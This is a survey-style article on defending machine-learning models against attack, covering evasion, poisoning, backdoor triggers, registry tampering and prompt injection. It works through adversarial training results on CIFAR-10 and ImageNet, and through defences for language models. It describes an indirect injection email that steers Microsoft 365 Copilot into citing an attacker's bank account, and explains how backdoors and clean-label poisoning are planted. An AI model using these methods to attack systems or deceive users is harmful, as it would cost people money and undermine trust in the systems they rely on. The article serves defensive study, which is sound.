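# Adversarial training, ensembles and continuous behavioural validation as defences of model integrity

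## What model integrity is and how it is attacked

Model integrity is the property that a deployed machine-learning model behaves as the people who approved it intended, and that nobody has altered or steered it without authority. The word "integrity" comes from information security, where a file has integrity if its contents have not changed. A model needs a stricter test because an attacker can cause wrong answers without changing the approved model, either by finding an input that it processes incorrectly or by tampering with its training data before approval.

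Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. In its taxonomy of the field, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended purpose and produce the predictions the adversary wants. Attacks on availability (which stop a system from serving its users) and on privacy (which extract its data or the model itself) are separate categories. Drift is also separate, because it is a change in performance that no attacker caused, such as when customers change their habits and an old model becomes less accurate. From outside, drift can look much like an attack.

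Three engineering defences recur in the guidance. Developers can train a model on attacks so that it resists them, combine several models so that the sound ones outvote a deceived or corrupted one, or test a model repeatedly and compare the results with those recorded when it was approved.

### The parts that decide behaviour

A bank might screen payments for fraud with a classifier. For each payment, the bank's software collects a few dozen features, such as the amount, the hour, the payee, the device and the age of the account. The model turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and if the score exceeds 0.80, the bank holds the payment for a person to review. That outcome depends on the past payments and labels in the training set, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the code that computes the features, and the 0.80 threshold. A component is any part like these that shapes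 what the system does.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a catalogue of AI threats and countermeasures called the AI Exchange. The asset list in its chapter *General controls* covers training, validation and test data, model parameters, data and models from outside suppliers, and text that the software automatically adds to the model's input. This added text matters most for language models, whose behaviour depends on a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), documents that the software retrieves and pastes in, adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a larger model) and the tools the model can call. Where a system has sensors, they are components too, since a camera determines what input a vision model receives.

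### Four ways to corrupt a fraud classifier

The attack that takes the least effort, evasion, changes none of these components. The attacker instead manipulates an input at the time of use so that the unaltered model gives a wrong output. Such an input is called an adversarial example. A thief with stolen credentials can't change the age of the account, but he can choose the amount, time and payee of a transfer. If the classifier holds a transfer of €4,800 at three in the morning but passes three transfers of €1,600 in the afternoon, the smaller transfers are adversarial examples.

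Researchers usually pose this search as an optimisation problem. Given a model f and an input x, find the smallest change δ that produces the output t the attacker wants:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. In an image, almost any small δ is allowed, since every pixel can change a little. Changes to a payment are more constrained, because the fields must stay valid and the sum must stay worth stealing. Similar constraints hold in network security, where NIST reports that methods built for images produce impossible examples.

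Real attackers often do without mathematical methods. NIST's taxonomy and *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, both include an example. It involves a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that harvest passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. According to MITRE, pages with doctored logos got past the model that detects brand impersonation, but other models in the same detector flagged them.

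Poisoning is the manipulation of training data or weights so that the resulting model misbehaves. OWASP's *Development-time threats* says an attacker can reach the data in storage, in transit, at the supplier, or through ordinary use of a system whose operator later trains on what it collects. The last route requires no break-in. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month and labels a payment legitimate unless a customer disputes it. A gang that owns the accounts at both ends can send hundreds of payments to a shell company and dispute none of them, so the bank trains its model to treat the company as a legitimate payee. This is what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the records but does not control the labels.

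Some poisoning spoils the model's answers on everyday payments, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the planted misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, the bank might buy a ready-made model and fine-tune it on its own records, after somebody at the supplier has arranged for any payment that ends in 37 cents and carries a certain reference code to score close to zero. OWASP gives a similar example, in which a fraudulent transaction escapes detection because of its specific amount. It explains that the buyer would struggle to notice because there is no code to review for a backdoor, the parameters make no sense to a human reader, and tests usually use normal cases.

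OWASP uses "backdoor" and "targeted poisoning" interchangeably, whereas NIST reserves "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen inputs and requires a planted pattern, or trigger, for a backdoor. NIST's usage is more helpful because an attacker can reuse a trigger. The attacker must also act twice, first to plant the trigger and then to present it, so OWASP's *Input threats* lists the second step as a form of evasion.

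An attacker could swap a supplied model if the registry that stores it lets outsiders make changes. In a 2023 case catalogued by MITRE, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet. The registries held over 1,000 distinct AI models, and about 70% of the registries allowed outsiders to write as well as read. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise, so it shows that the models were exposed but doesn't prove that anyone replaced one.

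The remaining manipulation needs no machine learning. An intruder, or a bribed employee, changes the bank's threshold from 0.80 to 0.98. The weights are unchanged, so a checksum of the model file still matches, but most of the fraud goes through. Changing the code that computes the features, so that it reads euros as cents, would do similar damage. For this reason, OWASP wants integrity checks to cover configuration files, inference code and everything else a model needs in order to run. Configuration errors can also enable the other attacks. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the pipelines that build and deploy models, warns that a single misconfiguration can lead to stolen credentials or poisoned training data.

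### Prompt injection

Unlike the fraud classifier, a language model takes in its instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect if the attacker leaves them in a web page, email or document that the system will read later. OWASP separates prompt injection from evasion because evasion feeds the model misleading data, while injection feeds it instructions.

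In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that stores incoming email in a database and uses it to answer questions. According to MITRE, the researchers sent an email written so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee asked for a supplier's bank details. The email contained the attacker's account number and instructions to use the email as the only source and cite it. The employee would see a confident answer with a reference and wire the money to the attacker's account. Microsoft replied that it was investigating and improving its protections.

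A downstream fraud classifier would help little here, because the payment comes from the real customer, on the usual device, in office hours. The attack is also hard to place among the other four, because the email is an input from a stranger and, once the assistant has retrieved it, also a component that shapes behaviour.

### What the attacker knows, and how to measure success

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The card thief can change payments and see which ones pass, while a corrupt supplier can change the model's weights but may never see the bank's records. NIST classifies attackers by capabilities such as control over training data, the model, source code or inputs at the time of use, or only permission to send queries. It also classifies them by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything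 about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between.

White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to establish the worst case. But an attacker's ignorance of the model protects it less than one might hope. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP estimates thousands, and about a tenth as many for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Rate limits slow these attacks down. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. For the card thief, every query is also a payment attempt that might get the card blocked. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, crafts adversarial examples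 against it, and then tries them on the real target, so the search for these examples requires no queries to the target.

Knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the bank adds a second classifier, an adaptive thief looks for payments that pass both. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. A robustness figure from a test with no adaptive attack therefore deserves little trust.

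The figures themselves come in a few standard kinds. Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that a model handles correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under a stated attack. For n inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, and with S(xᵢ) for the set of changes that the threat model allows on each input, the ideal versions are:

clean accuracy = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

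robust accuracy = (number of i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S(xᵢ)) / n

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include leaving the input unchanged. Testers can rarely try every δ, so they run a particular attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

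These measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. The classifier catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly holds 110 honest payments, so it is right 9,880 times and its clean accuracy is 98.8%. The thieves then alter the 90 payments it caught, and 60 of them get through. Robust accuracy is 98.2%, only 0.6 percentage points lower, but the attack success rate is 67%. The gap can be even wider with a backdoor, because clean accuracy may not change at all while nearly every payment with the trigger gets through. For rare events like fraud, the attack success rate is therefore the first measure to check.

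NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, so a bank that hardens its fraud model against attack should expect to hold more legitimate payments or miss more ordinary fraud.

### Resisting, outvoting and detecting

Each of the three defences depends on an assumption about the attacker. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks generated against it, with the correct response as the target. This makes the classifier resist altered payments if the training attacks resemble the ones thieves will use. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or runs, usually by vote, and can outvote a deceived or poisoned member if the members do not fail together. Behavioural validation runs the model on chosen tests and compares the results with an approved baseline, which records the version, configuration and test results of the model the bank accepted. It detects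 a change if the tests reach the behaviour that changed, but it prevents nothing by itself.

Both public catalogues contain versions of adversarial training, ensembles and continuous behavioural validation. In ATLAS they are "mitigations", which MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent an attack technique from succeeding. The ATLAS descriptions below are based on PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue.

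| Defence | OWASP AI Exchange | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train adversarial: add adversarial examples, with the correct output, to the training set | Model Hardening: make models robust to adversarial inputs, for example by adversarial training |
| Ensemble | Model ensemble: train several models on random splits of the data and ignore one whose output deviates | Use Ensemble Methods: use several models at inference to increase robustness |
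| Behavioural validation | Continuous validation: test the model frequently against an appropriate test set to detect sudden changes | Validate AI Model: check the model against adversarial data and backdoor triggers, among other things |

The OWASP and ATLAS entries match less closely than their names suggest. OWASP's ensemble is meant to counter poisoning, so it splits the training data, and OWASP says it works less well as the attacker poisons more of that data. The ATLAS entry covers models combined at the time of use. The two catalogues differ on validation. PromptRiskDB lists backdoor triggers among the things the ATLAS control should cover, while OWASP warns that continuous validation typically misses them. OWASP also warns that adversarial training "may not generalize well to new attack methods" and adds considerable cost to training.

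The lists are also still growing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than ten new mitigations, wider coverage of language models and agents, and a move to monthly releases.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the same attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article prescribes no particular technique. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law entered into force that month and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit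 scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would ordinarily not apply to the bank's payment classifier, though it would apply to a model that scores the bank's loan applicants.

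## Adversarial training against small changes to an input

Researchers have developed adversarial training mostly on image classifiers, because the attacker's options are easy to state for images. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, so a model receives 3,072 numbers. In the standard threat model, a white-box attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice such a change. According to RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defences of this kind, an undefended model that labels 94.78% of the test images correctly gets none of them right after the attack.

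### Finding a bad input and training on it

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Adversarial training reduces the loss on altered inputs instead. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem nested inside another. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and S(x) for the set of permitted changes to an input x, training looks for:

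min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that does the most damage to the current model, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case damage small.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows:

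1. Add a small random change to each image, inside the permitted region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the permitted region back to the region's edge. This is the projection.
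5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, with the correct labels as the target.

Steps 2 to 4 replace δ with Π(δ + η · sign(∇L)), where η is the step size and Π is the projection. For example, suppose a single input value starts at 128, can range from 120 to 136, and changes in steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, PGD moves the value to 130, 132, 134 and 136, and the projection keeps it at 136 during any further steps. The search starts again for the next batch, because changes that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones.

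A linear classifier shows why such small changes do so much harm. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding up the results, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted change per input is 8/255, or about 0.031. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.0003, but they all push the same way:

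3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score of a cat image therefore falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the model classifies it as a dog. If the 3,072 changes had the same size but random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. A model can therefore classify images correctly despite random noise and still have no protection against an attacker.

More generally, the attacker can move a linear score by up to the permitted change times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Adversarial training makes the classifier keep a margin of at least that amount, which favours a small sum. A classifier that gives a weight of 0.05 to 100 informative inputs and ignores the rest has a sum of 5, so the same attacker can move its score by only 0.16. But it also loses any information about the picture in the other 2,972 inputs. Using many weak signals can make predictions more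 accurate, but it also lets an attacker combine small changes to many inputs into a large change in the score. This is one source of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

The loop takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Madry and colleagues took seven steps per batch on CIFAR-10, so their training needed roughly eight times the usual computation. Faster methods take one large step instead. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a single-step method with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. At the usual limit of 8/255, the single-step model reached 22.68% robust accuracy with far less computation than the ten-step model, which reached 23.78%.

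At a limit of 32/255, however, the single-step model's robust accuracy fell to zero, while ten-step training kept 4.13%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the crude attack used in training but remains highly vulnerable to a more careful one. Adding a term to the single-step training loss prevented the collapse and kept robust accuracy at 3.46%. Even then, the model classified few attacked images correctly, so more careful training cannot make up for a very large limit on the attacker's changes.

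### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A robustness test may also fail to find adversarial examples that exist. This can happen through gradient masking, in which a defence or an accident of training makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model sees it. Almost any tiny change leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot find a way to improve its attack. The tester wrongly concludes that the model is robust. A value of 108 rounds to 96, but raising it by only 8, to 116, makes it round to 128, so the rounding turns a change of 8 into one of 32. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, or can ignore gradients and search by trial and error.

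In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe early defences such as randomisation and removing noise from the input, and report that adaptive attacks later defeated most of them. They count adversarial training among the most effective methods that remain.

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack so that the developers of a defence do not choose the attacks used to test it. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*, two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a ratio of the model's scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth, Square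 Attack, alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It needs only the model's outputs, so a masked gradient does not stop it.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on its entries, and its lowest CIFAR-10 results show why the field needed a common test. Two defences that appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 classify only 0.28% and 0.26% of the images correctly under attack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that changes how the network's neurons compete, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% after 30 more runs of Square Attack. Another defence, built on an existing robust model, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers included adversarial examples made against the original model. The leaderboard's accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive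 attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. Automatic warnings also help. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%.

The AutoAttack figures for ordinary adversarially trained models are well supported. Scionis and colleagues assembled a partly different set of attacks and allowed it 12,000 passes through the model per image. Across 13 models in the standard threat model, which limits the change to each value separately, the new set did 0.2 percentage points worse than AutoAttack on average. When the limit applied to the overall length of the change, the new set did 1.5 points better. All its attacks rely on gradients, so the close agreement is only weak evidence that AutoAttack's figures are accurate for defences that mask gradients.

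Only a certificate, a proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction, rules out undiscovered attacks. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has such a proof for 32.24% of the images, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, can also provide certificates.

### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

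On RobustBench, the model that Madry and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a method that lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Its training loss has two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S(x) of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first part rewards correct answers on unaltered images. In the second, D measures how far the predicted probabilities shift when the attacker alters the image, regardless of the correct label. A larger β makes predictions more stable but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With the same network design as Madry's, TRADES gained 9 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2 points of clean accuracy.

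Much of the later progress came with more data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 50 million images from an image generator to the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They used the results to allocate computation more efficiently, and beat the previous record with about 20% less training computation. Their best model used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real training image in CIFAR-10.

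*MeanSparse* (2024) then added a processing step to that trained model and seemed to take the lead with 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the extra step reduced the figure to 73.10%, below the score of the model without it. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, against 42.66% for the original model. These are the main CIFAR-10 results, with the best known attack on each model:

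| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Synthetic training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | none |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million, through the model it modifies |

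The attack success rate, meaning the share of images a model would otherwise get right that the attacker makes it get wrong, is about 49% for Madry's model and about 21% for the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues. This is real progress, but it has slowed. In April 2026 the leaderboard's top ten all dated from 2023 or 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which appeared in June, still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

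ImageNet is closer to practical use, with 1,000 classes and photographs that each enter the model as 150,528 numbers. The standard limit there is half as large, at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack against ten ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images, and the best model retained 53.9% accuracy.

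Robustness papers usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy an undefended model would have achieved. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points. The ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe, so the loss looks smaller than it would against current practice. The averages also include weak early defences.

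The newest models do better but still lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel puts the best undefended CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%, while the leading robust model reaches 93.68% and so makes about twelve times as many mistakes. Some of that difference comes from the network design. The robust model is only 1.1 points behind RobustBench's own undefended model, but the undefended model is a smaller network trained without the leader's 300 million extra images.

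NIST calls the trade-off inherent, and the linear example supports this where accuracy depends on many weak signals. But the usual training method also seems to lose some accuracy unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues identified the training images whose classification an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual change, and trained on them with much weaker changes or none. This barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the changes on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness. The experiment shows that developers can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it used only one small network on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't establish how much.

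Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, instead aim to raise the probability that a small random change to the input leaves the model's answer correct. Their method still generates adversarial examples, but it gives the most damaging ones the least weight in training, so that rare extreme cases do not dominate. This suits a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is riskier against a deliberate attacker, who will look for those rare cases.

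### Attacks outside the permitted region

All these results rest on the assumption that the attacker stays within the limits used in training. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring the change in another way. The standard limit, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each value separately. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

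Scionis and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models under all three limits. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The models in the first two rows have the same network design and come from the same researchers.

| Changes used in training | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | ℓ1 limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
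| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

Training against ℓ∞ changes carries over well to the ℓ2 test but hardly at all to the ℓ1 test. The likely reason is how much each limit lets an attacker change a single value. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.009, well within the 0.031 allowed in training. An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker change a dozen values all the way from dark to bright, a much larger change to each value than any in ℓ∞ training. Stronger models have the same weakness. One of the best ℓ∞-trained models in the study keeps 67.8% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit, 71.1% under ℓ2 and 11.3% under ℓ1.

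The model in the last row, which was trained on all three kinds of change at once, does worse than the ℓ2-trained one in every column, though other differences between the two models may explain part of this. The ranking of defences also depends on the size of the permitted change. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. The top model on a leaderboard is therefore the best for one kind of change at one size, and may not be the best for others.

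Real attackers have no reason to stay within these limits. Cropping an image, one of the tricks used against the commercial phishing detector, can change most pixel values by far more than 8. The thief who splits a €4,800 transfer into three cuts the amount of each payment by two thirds. The bank can train its classifier on split payments once it has thought of them, but training against tiny changes to the amount would not have prepared the classifier for them.

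Go offers a cleaner test because its rules fix what an opponent may do, so nobody has to guess a permitted region. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers had trained adversaries, programs built solely to beat it, that won with a "cyclic" attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it.

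*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-built positions that contain the attack, repeated rounds in which adversary and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but new adversaries trained against the defended systems beat all of them.

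Most of the reliable new attacks were also cyclic, so the retrained systems had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. The adversaries needed many practice games against each repaired system, and a defence that forces every attacker to do this work has some value. But Go systems play at a superhuman level on average and face a narrow set of legal moves, and retraining on attacks did not make even these systems safe from a new search for weaknesses. Developers who train language models on attacks face a much larger set of possible inputs.

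### Why a gap remains

Some of the remaining failures on the standard CIFAR-10 test may be unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements that robust accuracy should level off near 90%, however much computation a developer adds. They also showed people images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because some changes alter a picture so much that the original label no longer fits. If so, a robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 16 points below the achievable maximum, rather than 26. The human study was small, and its finding conflicts with the common assumption that changes within the limit never fool people.

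Researchers disagree about the cause of the rest. The oldest proposal, which the linear example illustrates, is that networks behave almost linearly near an input, so thousands of tiny effects add up. This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that one step along the gradient would find the worst change, yet attacks with many steps work much better. Another proposal is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see, so an attacker who alters those patterns changes the answer.

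A third explanation is a shortage of data. In a simple mathematical model, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the square root of the number of values in each input, while a few examples can be enough for ordinary learning. The gains from synthetic images fit this explanation. But going from 50 million to 300 million images and using a larger network added only three points, so more data alone looks like a slow way to close the gap.

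Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the common cause is geometric. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images to which a network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident that it sees, say, a cat. They then measure in how many independent directions the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio:

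(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, the ratio is about 10. For images that an undefended network confidently assigns to one class, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of these images look like noise to a person. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do, which is the "exponential misalignment" of the title. These "cats" fill so much of the space that any photograph of a dog has one very close by, which is an adversarial example. In a simplified model that replaces the real sets with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid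 grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have smaller sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this across 18 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times that of real photographs. For a few classes in those networks, the sampled images began to look like horses, dogs and deer. The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had sets just as large. In CLIP, a string of random letters produced about as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom". All the CIFAR-10 networks receive the same 3,072 numbers, yet their robustness differs widely, which is evidence against the older view that adversarial examples are an inevitable result of having so many inputs.

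The cause remains uncertain because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to shrink these sets. Adversarial training may reduce their spread as a side effect of making the network robust in some other way. The sampling method also links the two main findings. Random noise varies in nearly all 3,072 directions, so if the network becomes confident after a small adjustment to the noise, the sampled images keep almost all of that variation. A high participation ratio may then be largely a result of the set lying close to the starting noise, although the researchers count the two as separate evidence.

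Robust networks are generally less confident than undefended ones, typically giving 60% to 70% confidence to real images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold selects a more unusual set for them. Mathematically, this set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose confidence varies smoothly, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which is a looser notion of dimension. A direct test would be to train networks to reduce that spread, without using adversarial examples, and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

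## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Changes to a text have no natural measure of size like the pixel limits used for images. An attacker can replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, swap a word for a synonym or rewrite the whole sentence. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, warn that a detector hardened against one of these kinds of change may still fail against the others. They cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma in which lookalike characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

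Someone who disguises a hateful post must preserve its meaning for the post to have its intended effect. A prompt injection attacker does not have this constraint and can use any text that makes the model carry out their instruction. The set of permitted changes therefore has no obvious boundary.

Attacks on language models are also harder to find. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value slightly, but there is no token slightly further along the gradient from "invoice", so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to find promising swaps, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Madry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps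 per batch of images.

Researchers also have to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded. SEP, a common benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the response contains a particular word. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that this rule also counts "cat" inside "indicate". They checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that 67 of the reported successes were false. They switched to nine verdicts from three language models, all of which had to agree, and this method made no errors on the same responses. But judge models can also be manipulated, so Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand.

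### Training on prompts, embeddings and activations

The simplest form of adversarial training for language models uses attack prompts that people or programs have already found. Developers pair each prompt with the response the model should have given, such as a refusal or an answer to the user's real question, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Finding enough strong prompts takes a lot of computation. According to Chen and colleagues, the fastest gradient-based attacks need about one minute of GPU time per training example.

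Continuous adversarial training avoids the search for words. Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Developers can change these numbers in small steps along the gradient, just as PGD changes pixels. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a version by Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) whose training loss has two parts. In simplified form:

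max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(E(x) + δ), y) + L(f(E(u)), v)

Here E(x) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request x, and y is the safe response. The second part uses an ordinary request u and its normal answer v to keep the model useful. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so an attacker could not type them, and the method helps only if robustness to them carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it can. Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach against prompt injection and did not find it effective, so the benefit may depend on the kind of attack.

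In latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues (2024) instead perturb the activations, the numbers that the model's intermediate layers compute. An unforeseen attack or a backdoor in the weights must act through these layers, so developers can train against its possible effects without an example of the input. The perturbation limit ε is hard to choose because nobody knows how large a change in the activations a realistic attack would cause. Activation consistency training, a related method, teaches a model to compute similar activations with and without the attack text. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests this method against attackers trained separately on each defended model.

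### Preference training against injected instructions

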